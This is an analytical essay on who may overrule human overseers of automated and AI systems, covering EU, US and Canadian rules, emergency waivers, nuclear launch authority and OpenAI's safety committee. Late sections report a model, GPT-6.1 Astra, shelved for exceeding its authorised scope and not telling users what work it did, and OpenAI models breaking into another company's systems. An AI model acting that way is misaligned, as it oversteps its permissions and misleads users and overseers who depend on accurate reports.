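Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, binds federal departments. A department must rate each system's likely impact from level I, where the effects are brief and easy to reverse, to level IV, where they are irreversible. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

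Like the Platform Work Directive, it doesn't specify which human must make the decision, so an official's superior could make it instead. The original version did bind departments by requiring approval from the Treasury Board, a body outside the department, before a level IV system could operate. That approval covered the system as a whole and left decisions about individuals to the department.

Canadian officials may get better protection from a much older principle of public law. If a statute gives a decision to a particular official, a superior generally can't dictate the answer. In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the Supreme Court of Canada held the premier of Quebec liable for damages because he had brought about the cancellation of a restaurant owner's liquor licence, a decision that belonged to the liquor commission. The principle is less useful to an official who reviews software,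 because statutes often give the power to a minister. The official only exercises it on the minister's behalf, and the minister can decide differently.

New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, set a more detailed rule for state agencies. It originally barred them from using automated systems for public benefits, or for other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without meaningful human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its recommendations. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the law towards disclosing the tools that agencies use in employment decisions and keeping an inventory of AI systems, and appear to have removed the general duty of review. Even the original wording did not forbid an agency's managers from overruling the reviewer.

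### How often the law protects a refusal

| Law | Who is bound | What the human must do | May the organisation overrule the human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system, with the power to reject its output or stop it | Not expressly forbidden, apart from some biometric uses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions by software alone | Review the decision if the person asks, in the contract and consent cases | Not forbidden |
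| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, in the UK | Review the decision if the person asks | Not forbidden |
| California, SB 947 | Employers | Corroborate the output before discipline or dismissal | It may not use an output that the reviewer found wrong, but may act on other grounds |
| California, SB 1120 | Health insurers | Decide on medical necessity, as a licensed professional | Only another licensed professional may turn an approval into a refusal |
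| Canada, directive of 2019 | Federal departments | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Not forbidden by the directive |
| New York, 2024 act as first signed | State agencies | Review decisions, with authority to change them | Not forbidden |

Five of the seven rows have much the same entry in the last column, so the hypothesis holds up well. The Platform Work Directive also fits it. The two Californian laws are exceptions, though neither lets the reviewer veto the final outcome for the courier or the patient.

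One likely reason is that lawmakers were worried about machines. Jerry McNerney, the senator who introduced SB 947, said AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans" (Kobie, 2026, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*). An Italian court took a similar view in 2019, after software used by the education ministry had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. According to Biber, the judges held that software could play only an auxiliary role and could never fully replace an official's own inquiry. Neither statement helps when a manager overrules a reviewer, because both are human.

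Another reason is that data protection law generally treats the reviewer as part of the organisation. Both the GDPR and the UK's Article 22C give people a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the controller being the organisation that decides how to use their data. Because the reviewer acts for the company, her refusal is part of the company's own deliberation, and the company may still decide otherwise. This arrangement makes sense for ensuring that somebody is answerable for every decision, but it works badly for giving somebody inside the company the power to stop it.

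SB 947 goes further than the AI Act because Section 1522(c) imposes a consequence on the employer that depends on the reviewer's conclusion. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to appoint people with authority but does not specify what follows when they use it. The EU could copy SB 947 by adding a sentence to Article 26 that prohibits a deployer from acting on an output its assigned overseer has rejected. The manager's reversal would then be unlawful. A second sentence would be needed to stop the company from sending the same file to another reviewer, and the rule still wouldn't apply to a director who dismissed the courier for reasons unconnected with the software.

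## Who may set an overseer's decision aside

Legislators could easily forbid a deployer to act on an output that its reviewer has rejected. But reviewers make mistakes, and under such a rule nobody at the company could correct them. The case for accepting that cost runs roughly as follows:

1. An organisation often gains most from going ahead in exactly the cases where a good overseer would refuse.
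2. If it can overrule the overseer, it will do so in those cases.
3. The harm then falls on other people, or nobody can undo it.
4. So the power to overrule should not lie with the organisation.

Even if this argument is right, a court or regulator could still have the power to reverse an overseer's refusal. The argument only rules out reversal by the organisation whose plans the overseer refused.

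### Conflicts of interest

The example of the delivery company's courier illustrates this argument poorly. The company gains very little by dismissing an honest courier, and then has to train a replacement. If the manager overrules the reviewer, he has probably just misunderstood the problem with the tower blocks, and a second opinion from a better-informed colleague would help everyone.

The argument fits better where the organisation has a stake in the decision. An insurer saves most by cutting short the longest and costliest treatments, which often belong to the sickest patients. An AI developer that has spent a year training a model loses most by shelving it, whatever its safety reviewers have found. Managers also choose which refusals to overturn, and they rarely bother with one that costs the company nothing. So even if they usually want what the reviewers want, the refusals they overturn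 will come disproportionately from cases where the two want different things.

A hospital can reasonably let a senior radiologist correct a junior one if neither gains from the result. Without a conflict of interest, there is little reason to take this power away from the organisation.

### When the overseer is wrong

Suppose reviewers refuse 100 actions, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and a right refusal does as much good as a wrong one does harm. Letting managers overrule the reviewers helps only if the managers overturn more wrong refusals than right ones. Since there are four times as many right refusals, managers have to be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one.

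More generally, let q be the share of refusals that are right, H the harm that a right refusal prevents, and B the benefit that a wrong refusal blocks. If managers overturn a share w of the wrong refusals and a share r of the right ones, their power does more good than harm only if

w / r > qH / ((1 − q)B)

If H is ten times B, as it might be for a model whose weights nobody can recall, the threshold rises from 4 to 40. To exceed it, a manager who caught every wrong refusal would have to overturn fewer than one right refusal in 40, which is unlikely for someone with a launch date to meet.

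The same formula counts against making refusals final when reviewers judge poorly. If half their refusals are wrong and H equals B, letting a manager overrule them improves outcomes as long as the manager does better than chance. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' refusals carried little information about discrimination, so making them final would have protected almost nobody. Anyone who wants to make refusals binding should first find out how often they are right.

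Letting the company appeal to an outside body is a better remedy for an overseer's mistakes than letting the company overrule the overseer. The outside body will also get some cases wrong, but it has no launch date to meet, so its errors should be less biased towards approval. The action has to stay blocked until the outside body decides, or the company could get its way by acting while the appeal is pending.

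### A power that works without anyone using it

An organisation may have the power to overrule its overseers but not use it, because publicity, lawsuits and ordinary decency restrain managers. There is little evidence on how often organisations overrule their overseers, partly because so few keep a record. American immigration supervisors counteracted their officers' overrides, and Polish managers banned changes to job seekers' categories, but these cases don't show that overruling is typical.

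But an organisation's power to overrule its overseers can discourage refusals even when nobody uses it. The claim that organisations *will* overrule them is too strong, but the argument can rest on the weaker claim that overseers will reasonably expect to be overruled.

### Making the organisation pay instead

An economist might object that the company should be free to decide, as long as it pays for any harm it causes. It would then go ahead only when the gain exceeded the harm, so nobody would need a veto.

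This works if the company actually pays. Suppose a dismissal saves an employer 5,000 euros and costs the worker 20,000, but only one worker in ten sues and wins. The employer expects to pay 2,000 euros on average, so it goes ahead with the dismissal. To deter it, each successful worker would have to receive more than 50,000 euros. No payment can recover the copies of a model once it has been published.

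A harder objection is that refusals also hurt outsiders. If a hospital's reviewer wrongly blocks a program that would have found tumours early, some patients will die without anybody connecting their deaths to her decision. She is more likely to hear about the harm from programs she approved, which may make her too cautious. It would be better to let both patients' groups and the hospital appeal against a refusal than to give the hospital the final say, because the hospital's interests also differ from the patients'.

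### Who oversees the overseer?

An overseer with a final veto can abuse it. She might avoid blame by refusing to approve anything, or hold up a product until the company hires her cousin. She needs to answer to somebody outside the company if she doesn't answer to anyone in it.

If the overseer may refuse only on listed grounds, and must give written reasons, a refusal over the cousin's job is harder to disguise. A fixed, non-renewable term of, say, five years keeps the company from removing her for refusing, and also ensures that it won't be stuck with a bad overseer indefinitely. An outside body could remove her for misconduct during the term. She can't run the company, because she can stop actions but not order them. But she can still do a lot of damage by stopping them, so the threat of an appeal is also needed to restrain her.

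If an appeal body can set aside an overseer's decision, somebody has to oversee the appeal body in turn. Every chain of review ends with people who can be wrong. To answer the argument about conflicts of interest, it is enough that those people gain nothing from the action under review. American research ethics boards already operate without any appeal to the institution's own management.

However, an outside appeal panel that hears from the same company every month may come to share its outlook. The company will also pick the cases it cares about most and send lawyers, while the courier may not know there is an appeal. If the panel hears only from the company, it will probably reverse too many refusals.

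### When there is no time to appeal

Suppose a safety reviewer has refused to approve a new model because it is too good at finding flaws in software. A week later, criminals attack hospitals through a flaw that the model could help to fix, and an appeal would take a month. An emergency exception lets somebody set the refusal aside without waiting for an appeal and answer for it afterwards. Four existing rules show how much such exceptions differ.

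Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras used to search a crowd for a wanted man's face. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The European Commission's text of July 2026 shows no amendment to this paragraph, but the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules also delays it.

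The Executive Office of the President's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI at US federal agencies. These include suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, human review for people harmed by a decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and must stop using AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of the practices for a particular system.

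The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets by themselves. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Any official who takes part in these reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them.

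An American nuclear power plant operates under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows the plant to depart from its licence conditions, and so to set aside a decision of its overseer, the NRC. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure.

| Exception | Who decides | Grounds | How long | Who is told |
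|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | EU or national lawmakers | Two-person check would be disproportionate | No limit | The public, because it takes a law |
| M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations | No limit, but the officer must recertify yearly | The White House budget office within 30 days, and the public in summary |
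| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | "Urgent military need" | No limit | Congress's defence committees within 30 days |
| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | A senior operator or a superior at the plant | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate alternative apparent under the licence | The emergency | The NRC within an hour |

### Who grants the exception

Only a law can exempt police from the two-person check, so neither a police force nor an individual detective can waive it. But a parliament can exempt every police force in the country at once, and police are among the most likely users of these systems.

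The two American waivers are granted inside the organisation. The chief AI officer may not delegate the decision, so a senior person is always accountable for it. However, M-25-21 also makes this officer responsible for promoting AI across the agency, so the person who decides whether to relax a safeguard must also answer for slow adoption.

At the Pentagon, each of the three reviewing officials can block a weapon by withholding approval. If one does, a colleague who wants the weapon can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. The Deputy Secretary also approved the 2023 directive, so the same office controls both the rule and the exception. Each reviewer therefore has more power than an adviser but less than a veto, because a waiver can override a refusal.

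Under the nuclear rule, a manager can approve an emergency departure over a specialist's objection. In *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice restating a position from 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If a more senior manager is available, the decision passes to that manager, who needs neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement. An industry template had required both to agree, and the NRC answered that plants could adopt this stricter practice but didn't have to.

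### Whose emergency it is

The nuclear exception is narrow mainly because the plant may depart from its licence only to protect public health and safety, which is the purpose of the licence. A newer set of licensing rules in the eCFR allows departures on the same grounds, but also lets certain other licensed operators approve them.

A plant that wants to avoid an unnecessary shutdown has to ask the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the NRC can decline to enforce a licence condition when enforcing it would disrupt the plant without improving safety. A third route covers national security emergencies, but according to the eCFR, these must be established by an act of Congress or a presidential order, not by the plant. The plant can decide for itself only when the danger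 is immediate and waiting would harm the public.

M-25-21 has one similar ground, which lets the chief AI officer waive a practice that would increase overall risks to safety or rights. This might apply to a program that detects contaminated food, where waiting for a human reviewer would delay a warning. The other ground is that compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This ground protects the agency's work, and the agency partly controls whether it applies. An agency that cut its reviewers from 50 to 5 would soon have a backlog, and could then argue that human review was impeding its operations.

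"Urgent military need" is broader still, and the directive doesn't define it. Soldiers under attack from a new kind of drone may need a countermeasure within weeks. But in wartime, a defence department could describe most of its purchases as urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

### Expiry and notice

The Pentagon's 2023 directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to tell anyone outside it. Congress partly fixed this in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration. The department can still make a waiver last as long as it likes.

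The new duty also covers "any successor directive". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The waiver's terms may therefore have changed since 2023, but Congress must still be told about each waiver.

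The same memorandum, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, shows that a time limit on exceptions is easy to write. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may make exceptions for national security for up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers. The 2023 directive sets no time limit on fielding an autonomous weapon that the senior officials have not approved.

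The Pentagon can also weaken the review by rewriting the directive, without a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it must notify the defence committees of changes and explain them within 30 days, but it doesn't need their consent. A Senate committee proposed in June 2026 to write the review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That would take the decision to change the review away from the department. The bill would also put the Pentagon's testing office in charge of checking that the weapons work as expected. At the time, the department was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

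The public can't judge whether waivers are rare if only a few committees are notified. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, or to which weapons. M-25-21 is more transparent because it requires agencies to publish a summary of every waiver and its justification, or state that they have none. But a chief AI officer can recertify the same waiver every year indefinitely.

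### Ways round that need no waiver

Organisations can often avoid asking for an exception by classifying the case differently. M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. An official can also determine that a use on the memorandum's high-impact list isn't high-impact.

Directive 3000.09 exempts several classes of weapon from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text at the Pentagon, argues in War on the Rocks that these exemptions are justified because such systems have existed for decades and ordinary reviews suffice. His argument seems reasonable for guns that shoot down missiles.

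The exemption for "semi-autonomous" weapons is harder to defend. These weapons attack only targets that a human operator has selected. If an AI system proposes 100 targets and an operator clicks "approve" on each, the weapon may well count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. An operator who rubber-stamps targets could therefore remove three senior officials' power to refuse. Witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control because AI leaves so little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The boundary of the exemption is also unsettled, since Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

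The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't mean manual control of the weapon. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news outlet NOTUS, a defence official says that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. This is misleading, because American policy allows weapons that choose their own targets.

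Article 14(5) of the AI Act doesn't cover what happens if one checker confirms a match and the other rejects it. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm a false match with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Two fixed checkers would both confirm it only 4 percent of the time. If the deployer could ask up to five people and act once any two had confirmed the match, it would act on a false match about 26 percent of the time.

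### The president and the bomb

The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Advisers may object, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress can veto the order. Two officers in a missile launch centre have to act together, but they check only that the order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

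Officers must refuse an illegal order, which is some protection. But they would have minutes to judge whether it is legal, probably without the information the president has, and the president could look for someone more willing to carry it out.

A person decides whether to launch the missiles, and no machine can launch them on its own. The Senate committee's bill would reinforce this by forbidding the military to use AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not restrict AI that helps to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban, according to the Arms Control Association. Keeping AI out of the decision prevents a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake, but the committee's bill would not give anyone the power to stop a president from doing the same.

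Oversight needs a second person who can refuse. The president's authority is final, as an overseer's refusal might be, but it is a power to act, so there is no safe default if the president is wrong. The harm would also fall on millions of other people, and nobody could undo it. If those reasons justify a binding refusal for a fraud score, they justify one far more strongly for the president's decision.

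Defenders of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons argue that it is needed in an emergency. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and an enemy might be tempted to strike first if it believed that the president couldn't respond without finding a second official. This is a serious argument for sole authority while an attack is under way, but a much weaker one for sole authority to start a nuclear war when there is time to consult someone. Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, two of the lawmakers who proposed the ban on AI launch decisions in 2023, have also sponsored bills to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and authorised the strike. Under that rule, the president could still respond to a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval.

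### Telling an exception from a loophole

Suppose the delivery company's reviewers have a final say over dismissals and suspensions, and the directors want an exception for dangerous couriers. A bounded version might work like this:

- The company may act despite a refusal only if a courier seems about to injure somebody and nothing else would prevent it in time. Lost sales don't count, and neither does a shortage of reviewers, since the company decides how many to hire.
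- It may take only a step that it can reverse. It can suspend the courier on full pay, but it can't dismiss him.
- The suspension ends after 72 hours. Only an outside arbitrator can extend it, so the company can't renew its own exception.
- A named director signs the suspension. Within a day, the arbitrator and the courier receive the director's reasons together with the reviewer's reasons for refusing.
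- The company may not avoid these conditions by relabelling the case, for example by calling the suspension a "trial break".
- Each year, it publishes how often it used the exception and how often the arbitrator disagreed. If the directors use it every week, the arbitrator can withdraw it.

None of the four existing exceptions meets all these conditions. The nuclear rule comes closest because its grounds are narrow and it requires rapid notice, although the plant decides for itself when to use it. The Pentagon's waiver is the most like a loophole, because it neither defines the need that justifies an exception nor limits how long the exception can last.

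The requirement that a step be reversible also settles the case of the AI developer whose model could help hospitals under attack. An emergency exception could let the developer run the model on its own computers for a few named defenders and cut off their access when the danger had passed. The exception should not let the developer publish the weights over the safety reviewer's refusal, because the developer could not withdraw them later.

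## AI developers that bind themselves

When a developer wants to publish a model's weights over its safety reviewer's refusal, usually no one outside the company can stop it. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers show a new model to government agencies for up to 30 days before a broad release, but The Next Web (2026) points out that participation is voluntary and that the release doesn't need the agencies' approval. The European Union doesn't approve models before release either. Most of the rules that could block a release are therefore ones developers have made for themselves.

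### The commitment problem

A promise that its maker can cancel is binding only while keeping it is convenient, which is known as the commitment problem. Suppose a developer's directors promise never to release a model that the safety reviewers have rejected, but can repeal the promise by a majority vote. They will repeal it when the company would gain more from releasing a rejected model than it would lose through bad press, resignations and lost trust.

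If C is 200 million dollars, the developer will not release a rejected model worth 20 million, but it will release one worth 2 billion, probably after a vote to "update" the policy. This can happen even if the directors were sincere when they made the commitment, because G may turn out to be larger than they had imagined.

A company's good record of obeying its reviewers is hard to interpret. If the reviewers reject ten minor models and the company shelves all ten, outsiders learn that overruling the reviewers wasn't worth it in those ten cases. They learn very little about whether the company would shelve an eleventh model that might pay for its next data centre.

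To make the promise bind, the company has to raise C in a way it can't later undo. It can give an outsider a say over changes, oblige itself to warn people in time for them to object, or let somebody sue. A company might want this because it gains from being believed. For example, a rival may agree to slow down only if it expects the others to keep their word.

The main argument against binding promises is that rules about AI become outdated. A risk threshold set in 2023 could block a harmless model in 2026. That is a good reason to allow changes to the rules, but not to let the developer make them alone.

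### OpenAI's committee on paper

In May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to its full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, and five of the company's technical leaders also joined. The committee could only advise, which is the lowest step on the scale, and Altman sat on both the committee and the board it advised. Less than four months later, he left the committee and OpenAI gave it the authority to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns (Fortune, 2024). This was a large improvement, but the board could withdraw that authority as quickly as it was granted.

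In 2025 OpenAI gave up some of that freedom. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. They agreed not to in return for a list of commitments. California's are in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025 and published by the California Attorney General (2025). These are the paragraphs that matter most for the committee ("the company" here means the public benefit corporation):

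| Paragraph | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general promptly gets the contract and any material amendments |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors |
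| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the applicable risk thresholds would allow it. The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to its authority |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board |
| 19 | The attorney general gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of four listed changes |
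| 24 | A San Francisco court decides disputes |
| 27 | Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent |

Paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a model even if it passes every test the company has set. This matters because OpenAI writes its own risk thresholds, in a document called the Preparedness Framework. If the committee could halt only models that exceeded a threshold, managers could easily get a dangerous model past it by raising the threshold first.

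Under paragraph 8, which deals with motives, a director may not use revenue as a reason for a release. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that humanity benefits from getting a useful model sooner, so the paragraph probably rules out fewer decisions than it seems to.

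The committee's refusal is therefore close to final for the company's managers, but less so for the nonprofit's board. That board gave the committee its authority by written consent in September 2024, and boards can normally change what they have delegated.

### Three weeks' notice to move house

The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which neither can amend alone. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. This overlap weakens the contract as an outside check, because almost the same people would represent both sides if the boards wanted to narrow it.

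Such a change doesn't need the attorney general's agreement. Paragraph 11 only requires the nonprofit to give notice in advance, and doesn't specify how far in advance. Paragraph 19 requires OpenAI to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California, but it doesn't mention the committee. OpenAI might therefore be able to weaken the committee with only a day's notice.

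The committee's powers may be safer than this suggests, because paragraph 11 also provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. California could argue that removing this authority would break the memorandum, however much notice OpenAI gave. OpenAI could answer that its duty to announce material changes implies that it may make them. The question is untested, but a judge might well decide that OpenAI can adjust the committee's authority without abolishing its power to stop a release.

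OpenAI can't avoid the question by cancelling the memorandum, because paragraph 27 requires the attorney general's consent. This is the strongest part of the arrangement. Breaking the promise now exposes the company to a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. How much this adds to C in the commitment problem depends on whether an attorney general would sue. According to the memorandum's opening, OpenAI generates thousands of jobs in California and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, which a future attorney general would also weigh.

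Hardly anyone else could sue, because paragraph 23 confines the memorandum's terms to the two parties. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Someone harmed by a model that the company released despite the committee's refusal might have a claim for the injury, but would probably have no right to enforce the refusal.

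The nonprofit could sue the company under their contract, but its directors would be suing a company they also direct. Delaware law also lets shareholders with a large enough stake (usually 2 percent) sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose, but shareholders gain the most from a release. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and a federal jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk plans to appeal. His case concerned the move towards profit, so it doesn't settle who could defend the committee in court.

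### What the committee has done

Soon after the agreement, O'Brien (2025) interviewed Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He gave part of the answer in testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which Not For Private Gain quotes: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also testified that the committee's requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

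The committee's two formal requests to delay models are better evidence than most companies can offer. But nobody resisted them, so they don't show what would happen if management did. No refusal is publicly known to have stood despite open opposition. It is also not publicly known which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime.

Not For Private Gain has three complaints about how the committee works, the first of which concerns staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Any lack of staff seems to be the nonprofit's own choice, because under paragraph 13 of the memorandum the company must provide the services and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires. If the two disagree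 about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The boards also overlap. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director that paragraph 14 requires. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

Not For Private Gain's remaining complaint, which may be the most important, is that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "relating to safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell what the committee has the right to approve. Releasing a model surely counts, but resuming training, signing a military contract or skipping some monitoring might not. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, the group could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions leading up to the break-in.

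The advocacy group has reason to look for faults, and it acknowledges that much of the relevant information isn't public. A committee that worked well in private would look much the same from outside as one that didn't. But OpenAI could answer most of these complaints by publishing two documents.

On 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 15 percent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI over the next three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Given these views, he is unlikely to approve models as a formality.

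The statement mentions only the nonprofit's board. If Christiano is not also on the company's board, the appointment would meet the commitment in Delaware's version, which requires two nonprofit-only directors, including the chair. California's version differs slightly in requiring one of the nonprofit's "current" directors, as of October 2025, to give up any seat on the company's board. Christiano also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which the committee's confidentiality makes difficult.

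### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

Later that month OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that can browse the web and use apps by itself. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling users what work it had done, according to *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026).

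It isn't clear whether this was a safety veto. Young and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* both attribute the decision to OpenAI, and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), but none of them names the person or body that made it. If the committee halted the release over management's objections, this would be the strongest evidence yet that its power is real. If management decided by itself, the episode shows that OpenAI's managers sometimes put safety first, which is good news but doesn't constrain their future decisions.

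It is also hard to tell how much the decision hurt OpenAI. Jackson points out that the company had to scrap the model just before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to its rival Anthropic. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misleads its user is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. That is partly a judgement about quality that any software company makes. A harder test would come if the committee had safety concerns about a model that was popular with customers.

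Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but finds it alarming that OpenAI was the one to make it, because competitors that are further behind have an even stronger incentive to ignore safety problems. A committee inside one developer, however powerful, cannot restrain the others.

### Three dismissals

The members of the Safety and Security Committee are directors, but the people who test the models and investigate incidents are employees. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

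OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers because a thorough investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". On 9 October, a day after the researchers posted an open letter, it publicly defended the dismissals, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is addressed to the committee, among others, and gives a very different account. All three write that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, and they deny leaking to the press. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during an investigation for which OpenAI was still working out its policies. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says that board members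 and senior executives knew about this work and that sensitive details were removed from documents before they were shared. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Any sensible protection for overseers would also have to leave employers some power to dismiss people who really do mishandle secrets, particularly at a company whose secrets include the weights of dangerous models.

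But the dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI is right about the facts. Korbak et al. write that colleagues no longer know what is allowed and have become afraid to speak. Korbak et al. have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A researcher who has found something worrying in a new model and isn't sure whether she may discuss it with METR now has a strong reason to keep quiet. The committee could then approve the model without ever hearing about the problem, even if it kept all its formal powers.

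Europe's data protection officers face a similar difficulty, because a company may not dismiss them for doing their job but may dismiss them for other reasons. When the company that employs the overseer also investigates her and announces the verdict, its stated reason can't reassure anyone who doubts it. An outside arbitrator could hear such cases in private, which would also protect the secrets. The committee could also insist on reviewing any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect. It may already have that right, depending on what "relating to safety and security" means.

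The researchers asked for less than this. They wanted OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a public benefit corporation before OpenAI became one. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust gives outsiders power over who runs the company, but Anthropic has no equivalent of the approval right held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

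The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic says that the trust's five seats are for people with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and that the arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. OpenAI's committee has no comparable separation, since most of its members also sit on the company's board.

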